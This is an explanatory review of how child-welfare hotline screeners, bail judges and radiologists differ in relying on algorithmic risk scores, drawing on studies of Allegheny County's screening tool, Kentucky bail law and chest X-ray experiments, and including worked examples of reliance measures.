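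The difference in thresholds also depends on what the comparison controls for. Without controls, juniors and temporary staff were each about 12 percentage points less likely than seniors to screen in a referral with a score of 13. Controlling for the month and the supervisor cut both gaps to about 4 points. So almost two-thirds of the raw gap came from when people worked and who supervised them, or at least the model can't separate it from those factors. A manager who compared only raw screen-in rates would have attributed the whole gap to the screeners.

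Controlling for the details of each case changed the gap for temporary staff very little and widened the gap for juniors to about 6 points. Supervisors tended to give complex cases to experienced staff, which may explain some of the remaining gaps, since Cheng and Chouldechova could not control for what callers said or how they sounded.

The researchers also did not study whether any group made better decisions, because they had no good record of which children had been maltreated. The juniors' steeper slope could mean that they made better use of the score, or that they followed it when a senior would have correctly disregarded it.

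### Were experienced screeners better at spotting wrong scores?

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff coped with the fault because many had learned to read the records before the score was introduced. If so, people hired later might be more easily misled. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this on 14,475 referrals from before August 2018 that had both scores.

They compared referrals with the same shown score, as in the comparison between the Allens and the Bakers. Where the tool had not shown a flag, screeners were more likely to screen in a referral if its score was too low. The increase was 13.8 percentage points for seniors, 14.8 for juniors and 14.0 for temporary staff, with no statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.91). Given the standard errors, a true difference of a few points is possible, but a large one is unlikely. On average, new staff seem to have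 used information beyond the score as much as experienced staff did.

On unflagged referrals, scores that were too high made little difference to any group. On flagged referrals, a score that was too high was associated with a 5-point lower chance of a screen-in if a senior screener had handled the call, and with no clear change for the other two groups. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may have been better at giving supervisors reasons to override. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.24), so this is weak evidence that experience helped.

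During the fault, staff screened in referrals involving a Black child 3.5 percentage points more often than referrals about white children with the same displayed score. The gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for the fault, which had more often given white children scores that were too high. After the repair, differences in the referrals explained the gap. The three groups of screeners did not differ significantly in how their decisions varied with race in either period.

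These figures are group averages too, so some of the 11 seniors may have checked every file while others seldom looked beyond the screen.

### Did the tool make screeners more alike?

The 2019 evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in how much the 11 regular screeners differed in their screen-in rates or on two measures of accuracy. The first measure was the share of screened-in children for whom the investigation led to further action, or who were referred again within 60 days. The second was the share of screened-out children who were not referred again within 60 days. The evaluation also found no significant change within particular age and racial groups, but it probably had too little data to detect one there.

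These two measures reflect the quality of each screener's decisions more closely than anything in the studies of the fault or of experience, but they still depend on what investigators chose to do and on whether anyone called the hotline again. Neither measure involves the score, so a screener could do well on both by following it or by ignoring it.

The evaluation tested consistency among only 11 screeners, who are probably the same people as the 11 seniors, since Cheng and Chouldechova note that their definition produced the same number. The test therefore left out everyone who joined after the tool arrived. The hotline as a whole could have become less consistent even if these 11 remained as similar to one another as before, because newer colleagues screened in fewer families. The adjusted gap between juniors and seniors is 4 to 10 points, depending on the score, which is larger than the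 standard deviation of 3.5 points among the 11 screeners' screen-in rates. The two figures come from different models, so the comparison is only approximate.

The 2023 evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince lists no further analysis comparing screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova's data end in December 2019, about two months after the county extended its screen-out default to scores of 11 and 12. Almost all the evidence on how Allegheny's screeners differ therefore comes from before that change, and much of it comes from years when the tool showed them the wrong scores.

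## Why do some screeners follow the score and others set it aside?

Case records can show how closely a screener's decisions track the score, but not her reasons. To learn the reasons, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. By then the county had used the tool for about five years. The researchers sat with screeners through 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They asked staff to think aloud as they worked, and interviewed all 13 separately.

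The interviews can uncover screeners' reasons, but they can't show how many decisions each reason affects. They are also a poor guide to how common each reason is, because taking part was voluntary and people may work differently with a researcher beside them.

### What the staff know and what they believe about the tool

When staff disagreed with the score, they mostly cited facts about the family. In one case, a high score seemed to come largely from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child. The model had no record of the visit, and staff screened the referral in. Screeners also considered why someone was calling, and gave less weight to a string of earlier reports if they thought two separated parents were using the hotline against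 each other.

Reasons like these depend on the case, so they would make two screeners differ only if one gathered more facts or weighed them differently. Beliefs about how the tool works vary more from person to person. Most staff knew very little about its inputs because the county had deliberately told them little, for fear that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So they worked out their own theories. Screeners used to "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running it, and some left a relative out of the calculation, ran the score, then added the relative and ran it again.

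Staff correctly believed that earlier referrals and younger children raise the score. They were partly wrong in thinking that every extra person on a report raises it, because a larger number of children lowers it. A supervisor complained about the influence of public assistance records, which the county had removed from the model in November 2018.

Suppose two screeners see a 17 for a mother with five children. One believes the tool exaggerates the risk in large families, when it actually understates it, so she treats the 17 as a 14. The other takes the score at face value. They have the same facts and may be equally careful, but they will respond differently to the score for every large family they see.

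Staff also disagreed about whether the tool predicts the right outcome. It predicts removal from home within two years, while screeners and supervisors mostly ask whether a child is safe now. One supervisor said that truancy doesn't put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk, whatever the score. A screener objected that the county's own involvement raises the chance of removal, since only the county can remove a child. Some staff rejected screening on long-term risk altogether. Others thought it could complement their focus on immediate danger but didn't know how to combine the two.

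In 2018 a deputy director of the department described this as a problem of trust, and said getting screeners to believe the score was "a process". But distrust explains the behavior of only some screeners. A screener who thinks long-term risk is irrelevant to today's decision could set aside a score she believes is perfectly accurate, and better evidence of its accuracy wouldn't change her mind.

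Several people found the score most useful when they were undecided, and one followed it more when in a hurry. Mid-range scores, from about 10 to 14, helped hardly anyone. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues also found that caseworkers neglected mid-range scores. They studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions of 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, some of which had a score available. They identified only two decisions that caseworkers changed because of a high score. They found no opposition to the tool on principle, whereas one Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues, "I hate it". The Colorado researchers couldn't follow individuals from one meeting to the next, so they couldn't tell whether the same few people kept discounting the score.

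### Agreeing without trusting

Staff at Allegheny had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode flags. Nobody interviewed knew whether the analysts had an acceptable rate in mind, but several felt they had gone over it in some months. Some said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own best judgment. One described screeners asking whether they had to assign a referral just because it carried a flag, and said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

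Overriding a flag also took work. A supervisor had to write out her reasons, and staff doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Those who got replies often found them dismissive. Staff told the researchers that they disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they had grown used to it and partly because they had given up on improving it.

The pressure seems to have affected referrals without a flag too. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. During an observation, however, the same screener planned to close a referral, saw a score that was high but not high enough for a flag, and recommended an investigation instead, explaining, "I have to recommend it." This is a single case, but it is a reason to be careful with what screeners say about their own reliance on the score.

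Trust and agreement can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Decision matches the score | Decision goes against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the score | A screener thinks the tool does a good job and often agrees with it. (Documented by Kawakami and colleagues) | A screener who usually finds the score sound recommends closing a flagged referral because a doctor examined the child yesterday. (Invented; they describe no clear case) |
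| Doubts the score | Staff accept a flag against their own judgment because they know that analysts review overrides. (Documented) | A screener who finds the tool unreliable describes an override of a high score that seemed to come from the jailed father's record. (Documented) |

The screener in the top left cell also said that the score never changed their recommendation, so a screener who trusts the score and agrees with it still may not rely on it.

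A concurrence rate measures how often screeners follow the score, whatever they think of it. Imagine ten screeners with equal caseloads. Five trust the score and screen in 80 percent of their flagged referrals, and five doubt it and screen in 42 percent, so the team rate is 61 percent. The agency then starts to review overrides every month, and the doubters begin to screen in 80 percent as well, which raises the team rate to 80 percent. None of the ten has changed her mind about the score. Publishing each person's rate wouldn't show that five still doubt it, because all ten rates would be the same.

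Nobody has measured how much of the agreement between Allegheny County's screeners and the risk score comes from pressure. Decisions have matched predicted risk more closely since the tool arrived, which the county's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* treats as a sign that screeners use its information effectively. Fear of an override review would also produce a closer match. But staff felt pressure in the opposite direction too, from the caseworkers who have to investigate whatever the hotline screens in. The researchers watched one supervisor close a referral that scored 13, partly to spare the caseworkers, who had complained to that supervisor about other families screened in because of a flag.

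### Half the screeners were confident

Eighteen of the 21 call screeners answered the follow-up survey that Hornby Zeller Associates ran for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in early 2017. Nine of the 18 said they were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately.

Of the 18 staff, two strongly agreed that they were confident, seven agreed, eight disagreed and one strongly disagreed. Fifteen gave one of the two moderate answers, so the even split comes mostly from dividing people with mild opinions into two groups. The answers don't show that nine staff follow the score and nine reject it.

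The same people's reports of how often they used the score to inform a recommendation look even less like two camps:

| Reported use | Screeners |
|---|---|
| Always | 2 |
| Mostly | 5 |
| Sometimes | 6 |
| Rarely | 4 |
| Never | 1 |

The most common answer was in the middle. Of the 13 people who used the score at least sometimes, at least four weren't confident in it. The question left out mandatory referrals (those with a flag), so the answers don't cover the decisions counted in the county's concurrence rate, where a screener who doubted the score might follow it to avoid an argument. The published results also don't link any screener's answers to her decisions. Three of the screeners who didn't use the score said they had settled on a recommendation before running it, but their decisions could still have matched it nearly every time.

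Screeners also reported how often a score had seemed inaccurate, given what they had learned about the family. Thirteen of the 18 answered "occasionally", two "a moderate amount" and three "rarely". None said "never". The survey took place while the technical fault was putting wrong scores on the screen. The screeners may have been noticing its effects, so some of their doubt was probably justified.

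Part-time staff were slightly more confident, but there were only six part-timers, 11 full-timers and one person whose status is unknown. The county gives no breakdown of the answers. If, for example, three of the six part-timers and five of the 11 full-timers were confident, the rates would be 50 and 45 percent, and one changed answer could reverse the order.

### Who takes the blame for a mistake?

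Staff who worry about override reviews are responding to the consequences they might personally face for a decision. The best evidence on how such consequences affect the use of a risk score comes from bail courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases in Kentucky, where judges could already hear whether a defendant's predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and risk was calculated as before. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

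Albright's model of the judge's choice is simple. If a judge requires money, there is some chance D that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which has a cost to the judge of J. If she doesn't require money, there is some chance M that the defendant misses court or is rearrested, and she bears a cost B in blame. She requires money when

D × J < M × B

Suppose D is 0.5, J is 1, M is 0.2 and B is 4. Requiring money has an expected loss of 0.5 and release without it has an expected loss of 0.8, so the judge requires money. Now suppose that a recommendation to release halves the blame, because she can say that she followed the law. The expected loss from release falls to 0.4, so she releases the defendant, even though her estimate of the risk is still 0.2. If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, this one would not have changed her decision, since the risk levels were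 already available.

The recommendation changed judges' decisions. The risk scale ran from 0 to 24 points, with high risk starting at 14. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to release defendants without money bail just below that cutoff than just above it, because both the risk label and the share of defendants with earlier felony convictions changed there. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is the first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

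The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases and corrected for the rest, which leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Just above the line, judges released only 16 percent of defendants without money bail, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent, for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label.

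Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that the legislature may bear some of the blame for a lenient choice. But she did not observe how much blame judges expected, and there are other possible explanations. For example, judges might have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes. Her main results are also averages, so they don't show whether all judges changed their decisions a little or a few changed them a lot.

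If hotline staff close a report and the child is later hurt, everyone can see the mistake, while a needless investigation rarely makes the news. Allegheny's flag recommends investigating, which is already the safer choice for staff, and it makes closing the report riskier for them because a supervisor who overrides a flag has put her reasons in writing. The county's default to screen out low-scoring referrals is closer to the Kentucky law, since it helps protect staff from blame for closing a report.

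Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report a pattern that fits this idea. (Vaithianathan also led the team that developed Allegheny's tool.) Because of a software limitation, screening teams in a large county in the western United States could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to screen in somewhat fewer low-risk referrals and had no such effect on higher-risk ones. Teams may have used the score as cover, or they may have learned something from it that they didn't know. The effect faded over time, perhaps because teams returned to their routines.

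The personal risk of overriding a score can change while the person and the algorithm stay the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra agreement brought no clear benefit. The judges' trust in the algorithm is unlikely to have risen for only a few weeks. Screeners might similarly agree with more flags in the week before an override meeting, though no one has published figures on that.

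### Do experience, confidence or past errors predict who relies on a score?

If a screener's background predicted how much she would rely on the score, managers could more easily decide whom to train and how. In the hotline data, Cheng and Chouldechova found that junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did, but the repair of the technical fault may explain part of that difference. Most of the evidence on what predicts an individual's reliance comes from medicine.

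*Experience.* *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
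|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected the radiologists only partly. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

In an experiment on ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, advice that was right 86 percent of the time influenced the most and least experienced physicians equally overall. But medical students, and after them the least experienced physicians, were the most likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. A measure of average reliance would have missed this, because the inexperienced were mainly worse at telling good advice from bad, not more willing to follow advice.

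*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology images, found that more experienced people relied less on advice. The average weight of advice was 0.06 lower for each step up in clinical experience, from a baseline of 0.51 (p < 0.001). Lower reliance isn't always an improvement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which professional forecasters used an algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

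These findings may not carry over to a hotline. A radiologist and an imaging system work from the same image, but a screener also has information from talking to the teacher that the model lacks. An experienced screener may depart from the score more often because she learns more from the call, an effect that no mammogram experiment could detect.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people who began with more confidence in their own decisions relied slightly less on the AI's advice, by 0.03, but the result is borderline (p = 0.050). Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, by 0.08, though the reliance may have caused the confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more confidence in themselves than those who received none. Participants who relied on the advice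 more also gained more confidence, and this link did not depend on their initial confidence in themselves (p = 0.719) or in the AI (p = 0.144). So when a screener says that the score makes her feel surer, that confidence may be a result of her reliance on the score rather than its cause.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) summarizes several earlier experiments in which people relied more on a system after hearing or seeing that it was accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, reports that clinicians' trust sometimes collapsed after they saw an AI system make mistakes, even when it was performing as well as they should have expected. The review warns that reliance and stated trust can change independently. In two of the studies it covers, reliance did not change when developers added explanations or fitted the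 AI into clinicians' routines.

At Allegheny, one supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs. Kawakami and colleagues found that experiences like this had led some staff to distrust the tool. Yet the staff as a group believed they were overriding it less as the years went by, which suggests that past errors did not determine their behavior.

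## How can we tell whether a person relies on the score too much or too little?

Suppose a screener changes her mind half the time when the score disagrees with her. Whether that is too often depends on how often the score was right in those cases. Nobody knows whether the score is right during a live call, so researchers usually begin with test cases that already have an agreed answer.

### Cases with a known answer

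Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for such tests. Both use the two-step procedure and, like the switch fraction, count only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. If the question has only two answers, either the participant or the advice was right in every remaining case. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the formulas, which in words are:

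relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice after a wrong first answer / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Someone who never makes a mistake when she and the advice disagree gets a 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the advice gets a 1 on the first and a 0 on the second.

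Suppose a hotline writes 100 practice referrals and a panel of experienced staff agrees on the right decision for each. The tool's recommendation is right on 70. Two screeners, Irene and Paula, take the test. Each initially disagrees with the tool on 30 referrals and switches to its recommendation on 15 of them, so both have a switch fraction of 0.50.

| | Irene | Paula |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 60 | 80 |
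| Disagreed when the tool was right | 20 | 10 |
| Switched to the tool in those cases | 14 | 9 |
| Disagreed when the tool was wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Kept her own answer in those cases | 9 | 14 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Final answers that were right | 73 | 83 |

Irene rejects six correct recommendations and accepts one wrong one, so she mostly under-relies on the tool. Paula accepts six wrong recommendations and rejects one correct one, so she mostly over-relies. An agency couldn't tell them apart by their switch fractions or concurrence rates, since both screeners end up agreeing with the tool on 85 referrals.

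Paula and Irene each switch to the tool's answer in half of the cases where they disagree with it. Paula, the better screener, is relying on it too much, because her first answers are so good that the tool is usually wrong when it disagrees with her. Irene should switch more often, since the tool is right in two-thirds of her disagreements with it.

Some researchers ignore the answer people give before seeing the advice and count only how much correct advice they follow and how much wrong advice they reject. Paula follows 69 of 70 correct recommendations and rejects 14 of 30 wrong ones, while Irene follows 64 and rejects 9. Paula now looks better on both counts, and her over-reliance no longer shows. This method also counts 20 wrong recommendations against Irene even though she had given the same answers before she saw them. The choice of measure therefore matters, and researchers haven't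 agreed on one. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed.

Reducing one fault can make the other worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. Relative AI reliance was 0.3 to 32.9 percent higher when explanations included examples than when they only described the case's features. But relative self-reliance was 1.0 to 24.6 percent lower with examples than with no explanation. Both ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ, so we can't subtract one effect from the other.

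Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar problem with 240 people who judged used-car prices. An AI system combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications, and some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. The researchers made the combined advice right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. These participants still followed it more often when the assessments agreed, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Mishra and colleagues point out that we can't detect this from accuracy alone, because accuracy can improve either when people accept more correct advice or when they get better at telling correct advice from wrong.

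### Too much on high scores, too little on low ones

A single person can rely on the tool both too much and too little. Suppose a third screener, Gwen, takes a longer test in which the tool can recommend either investigating or closing. She disagrees with it 20 times when it recommends investigating and 20 times when it recommends closing, and the tool is right 10 times in each group.

| | Tool says investigate, Gwen first said close | Tool says close, Gwen first said investigate |
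|---|---|---|
| Switched when the tool was right | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kept her answer when the tool was wrong | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ended in an investigation | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Overall, her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 11/20, or 0.55. She chooses to investigate 34 of the 40 referrals, whether the score is high or low, so she over-relies on high scores and under-relies on low ones. She orders 16 needless investigations and makes two wrongful closures. A manager who saw only the two overall figures might conclude that she follows the tool more or less at random.

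Telling Gwen to trust the tool more would help with low scores but do harm with high ones. She may be inclined to screen in regardless of the tool, and treat a high score as support for what she already prefers. A hotline that tests its staff should therefore calculate both measures separately for each direction of advice, though each figure will then be based on fewer cases.

### The best result a person could have reached

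Both measures depend on whether a decision turned out to be right. But a screener can have good reason to follow the score and still be wrong. If a flag is right in 80 percent of similar cases, and she knows nothing that suggests otherwise, she should follow it. She will be wrong one time in five, and it would be unfair to call that over-reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the advice. The ideal decision-maker knows each answer's chance of being right and always picks the one more likely to be right. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this decision-maker picks the advice when it differs from the person's first answer. A person who picks the advice more often than that over-relies on it, and one who picks it less often under-relies.

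Suppose a screener and the flag disagree on 100 practice referrals. On 40 of them she knows only what is in the file, and the flag is right on 32. On the other 60 she also has a first-hand account from a doctor or teacher, and the flag is right on only 18. She would make 50 right decisions whether she always followed the flag or never did. The ideal decision-maker follows it on the first 40 and overrules it on the other 60, getting 32 + 42 = 74 right. Combining the score with the screener's own information can therefore add at most 24 right decisions to those 50, and the appropriate level of reliance is 40 percent.

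| When the screener follows the flag | Right decisions | Lost through the wrong level of reliance | Lost through choosing the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 40 without a first-hand account | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| On 40 chosen at random | 50 (on average) | 0 | 24 |
| On those 40 and on 30 of the others | 62 | 12 | 0 |

The framework divides the loss into two parts. Reliance loss is the gap between the ideal result and the best result possible at the screener's own level of reliance, and discrimination loss is the gap between that best result and her actual one. The framework expresses each as a fraction of the attainable gain, which is 24 here. The screener who follows 40 flags at random relies on the score exactly as much as she should but gains nothing from it, while the one who follows 70 relies on it too much and still does much better.

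The ideal decision-maker in this example has a relative AI reliance of 32/50, or 0.64, and a relative self-reliance of 42/50, or 0.84. Hotline staff therefore could not be expected to reach 1 on both measures with the information they have.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies these ideas to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and the reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal. But this hurt their performance very little compared with following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have helped them almost not at all. In another, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better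 at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using their answers.

The ideal is hard to estimate when every case is different. If an analyst treats each written report as unique, the "ideal" decision-maker effectively knows the outcome in advance, which brings back the problem of hindsight and sets the standard too high. Grouping similar reports makes the standard too low, because it loses some details a careful reader would notice. The researchers calculated both versions and drew the same conclusions from each.

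A hotline could use this benchmark on practice referrals, for which it has written down all the information available to the screener. Ordinary case records wouldn't work because they omit much of what the caller told the screener. One weakness of practice referrals is that the right answer is only what a panel agreed on.

### What individual radiologists gain from AI

If radiologists review the same images with and without AI, we can estimate how much each of them gains from it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) did this for 140 radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture, on a scale from 0 to 100. One group of 107 read 60 cases each, half with the AI's probabilities and half without. The other 33 read each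 of their 60 cases four times, with and without AI and with and without the patient's history.

The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference probability. The effect of AI is the error without it minus the error with it, so a positive effect is an improvement. Averaged over all findings, individual effects ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, so these effects are large enough to change some radiologists' rankings. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, effects ranged from −8.9 to 5.6 points.

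The extremes of any such range are partly due to luck, so Yu and colleagues shrank the estimates toward the average and split 136 of the radiologists at the median. The upper half gained 0.47 points on average and the lower half lost 0.36. The p-value for the difference is tiny but means little, because the researchers sorted people by the same estimates they then compared. The size of the gap after shrinkage is better evidence that radiologists really differ. It is still evidence about the group rather than about any one radiologist, because in the larger part of the study each person's figure comes from only 30 cases with AI and 30 without.

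Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict a radiologist's gain, either separately or together. When the researchers used all three to divide radiologists into two groups, the group expected to gain less gained 0.09 points and the group expected to gain more gained 0.07. Experience did protect radiologists from wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Both results can be true, because a person who resists bad advice may also ignore good advice.

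The radiologists' skill without AI didn't predict their gain either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error went with 0.36 points of extra gain, but when they used separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant. A link like the first one can arise from luck. Suppose a radiologist has bad luck with 30 cases that she reads alone. If she rereads them with AI, her luck will probably be more ordinary, and she will seem to have gained a lot. Across many people, this makes the weakest seem to gain the most. An agency that compares its screeners' errors before and after a new tool risks mistaking a change in luck for a benefit of the tool, especially if it picks out the worst performers first.

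When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 16.8 points. Such large misses were rare, but on average the radiologists failed to spot them. Predictions that were moderately too high increased their errors, while predictions that were too low by the same amount tended to reduce them. How well the radiologists coped with wrong advice therefore depended on whether it was too high or too low, as it does for the invented Gwen.

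These effects measure accuracy, which is only indirectly related to reliance. A radiologist whose effect is zero may have ignored the AI, or may have followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong, so that the gains and losses canceled out. The study tested only one AI model, and better models have since appeared, so the average effects may now be out of date. The warning about measuring skill and gain on the same cases applies to any model.

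Newer radiology papers add little about individuals. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer scans, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with help from a model, while one with 15 years and better unaided results did not. The researchers suggest that the second had less room to improve, but two readers are too few to distinguish that explanation from chance. Two reviews that pool many studies report results only for groups. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found no significant average improvement with AI among junior radiologists, senior radiologists or both together. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior doctors were less accurate than senior doctors when both used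 AI, but only after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan.

### When an agency never learns the answer

Every image in the chest X-ray study had a reference answer, but most of a hotline's decisions never get one because investigators visit only the families whom staff screen in. The investigators' findings are selective outcomes, meaning results that an agency observes only for cases decided one way.

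A screener who overrides a flag closes the referral, so the agency has no findings on the overrides it most wants to check. Later calls provide only some of the missing information, because a child can be in danger without anyone calling again.

Bail courts have the same problem in reverse. A court can see whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the fact that, within a shift, defendants reach judges more or less by chance.

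The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges went against 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain. Overall, they released 83 percent of defendants.

### How the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm

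The first step is to separate a judge's leniency from her skill. Suppose a judge releases 90 percent of defendants, more than the algorithm recommends. The researchers compare her with an imaginary version of the algorithm that also releases 90 percent, starting with the lowest scores. If she departs from the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, she will release the same defendants as this version, and the same share of them will miss court or be rearrested. If the shares differ, she must be ranking defendants better or worse than the algorithm does.

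The second step is to estimate what the rate of misconduct would have been if everyone in that lowest-scoring 90 percent had gone free. This has to be estimated because judges jailed some of the people the imaginary algorithm would have released. The rate among the people she released is already in the court's records.

Chance assignment makes this possible, because each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, one judge releases 80 percent of the defendants in the lowest-scoring 90 percent, and 15.0 percent of those she releases commit misconduct. A second judge releases 90 percent of this group, with a misconduct rate of 14.5 percent, and a third releases 98 percent, with a rate of 14.1 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 14.0 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. That is the estimated misconduct rate if the court had released the whole group,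 as the imaginary algorithm would have done. If the judge who releases 90 percent of all defendants has a misconduct rate of 17 percent, her rate is 3 points higher than the algorithm's.

In the third step, the researchers repeat the estimate for other score cut-offs to match each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Finally, they subtract the algorithm's rate from the judge's, adjust for chance error in the individual estimates, and calculate the shares of judges with positive and negative differences.

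An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. Both figures are the same in the study's 2025 journal version. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is about 28 percentage points.

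The estimate that 90 percent of the 62 judges did not beat the algorithm has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the share who did could be anywhere from almost none to more than a fifth. Ten percent would be about six judges, but the researchers can't reliably identify them. Still, luck doesn't explain all the differences between judges. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, the correlation between estimated performance in the earlier and later halves of each judge's cases was 0.64 after the researchers allowed for noise.

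### How much depends on the assumptions?

The method assumes that cases are assigned to judges by chance and that a busy or unusual shift affects all judges' decisions in much the same way. It also assumes, less safely, that the line continues straight to a release rate of 100 percent. Extended that far, the line gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for the whole sample if the court had released everyone, compared with an actual rate of 15.9 percent among released defendants. If both figures are right, the defendants whom judges jailed would have had a rate of only about 9 percent, so judges were on the whole jailing people who were safer than those they released. This surprising conclusion depends heavily on where the line ends. The 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, which grows to about 12 points when the estimate is used to work out the rate for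 the 17 percent of defendants in jail.

Angelova and colleagues tested the assumption by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge in each group. For the remaining defendants, they made the least and most favorable assumptions possible. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also did the analysis without relying on chance assignment, assuming first that no jailed defendant would have committed misconduct and then that all would have. The share of judges who did worse could then be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. An agency would learn about as little from its records if it ignored the missing outcomes.

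### What the comparison says about reliance

If a judge does worse than the algorithm when she overrides it, she is, on balance, relying on it too little. If she had followed its ranking, fewer of the people she released would have missed court or been rearrested. We could not tell this from her override rate, because the researchers found no significant link between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did.

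They also found no link with a judge's experience, sex, race, party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the margin of error is nearly as large, and with this many traits to test, one could easily appear to matter by chance.

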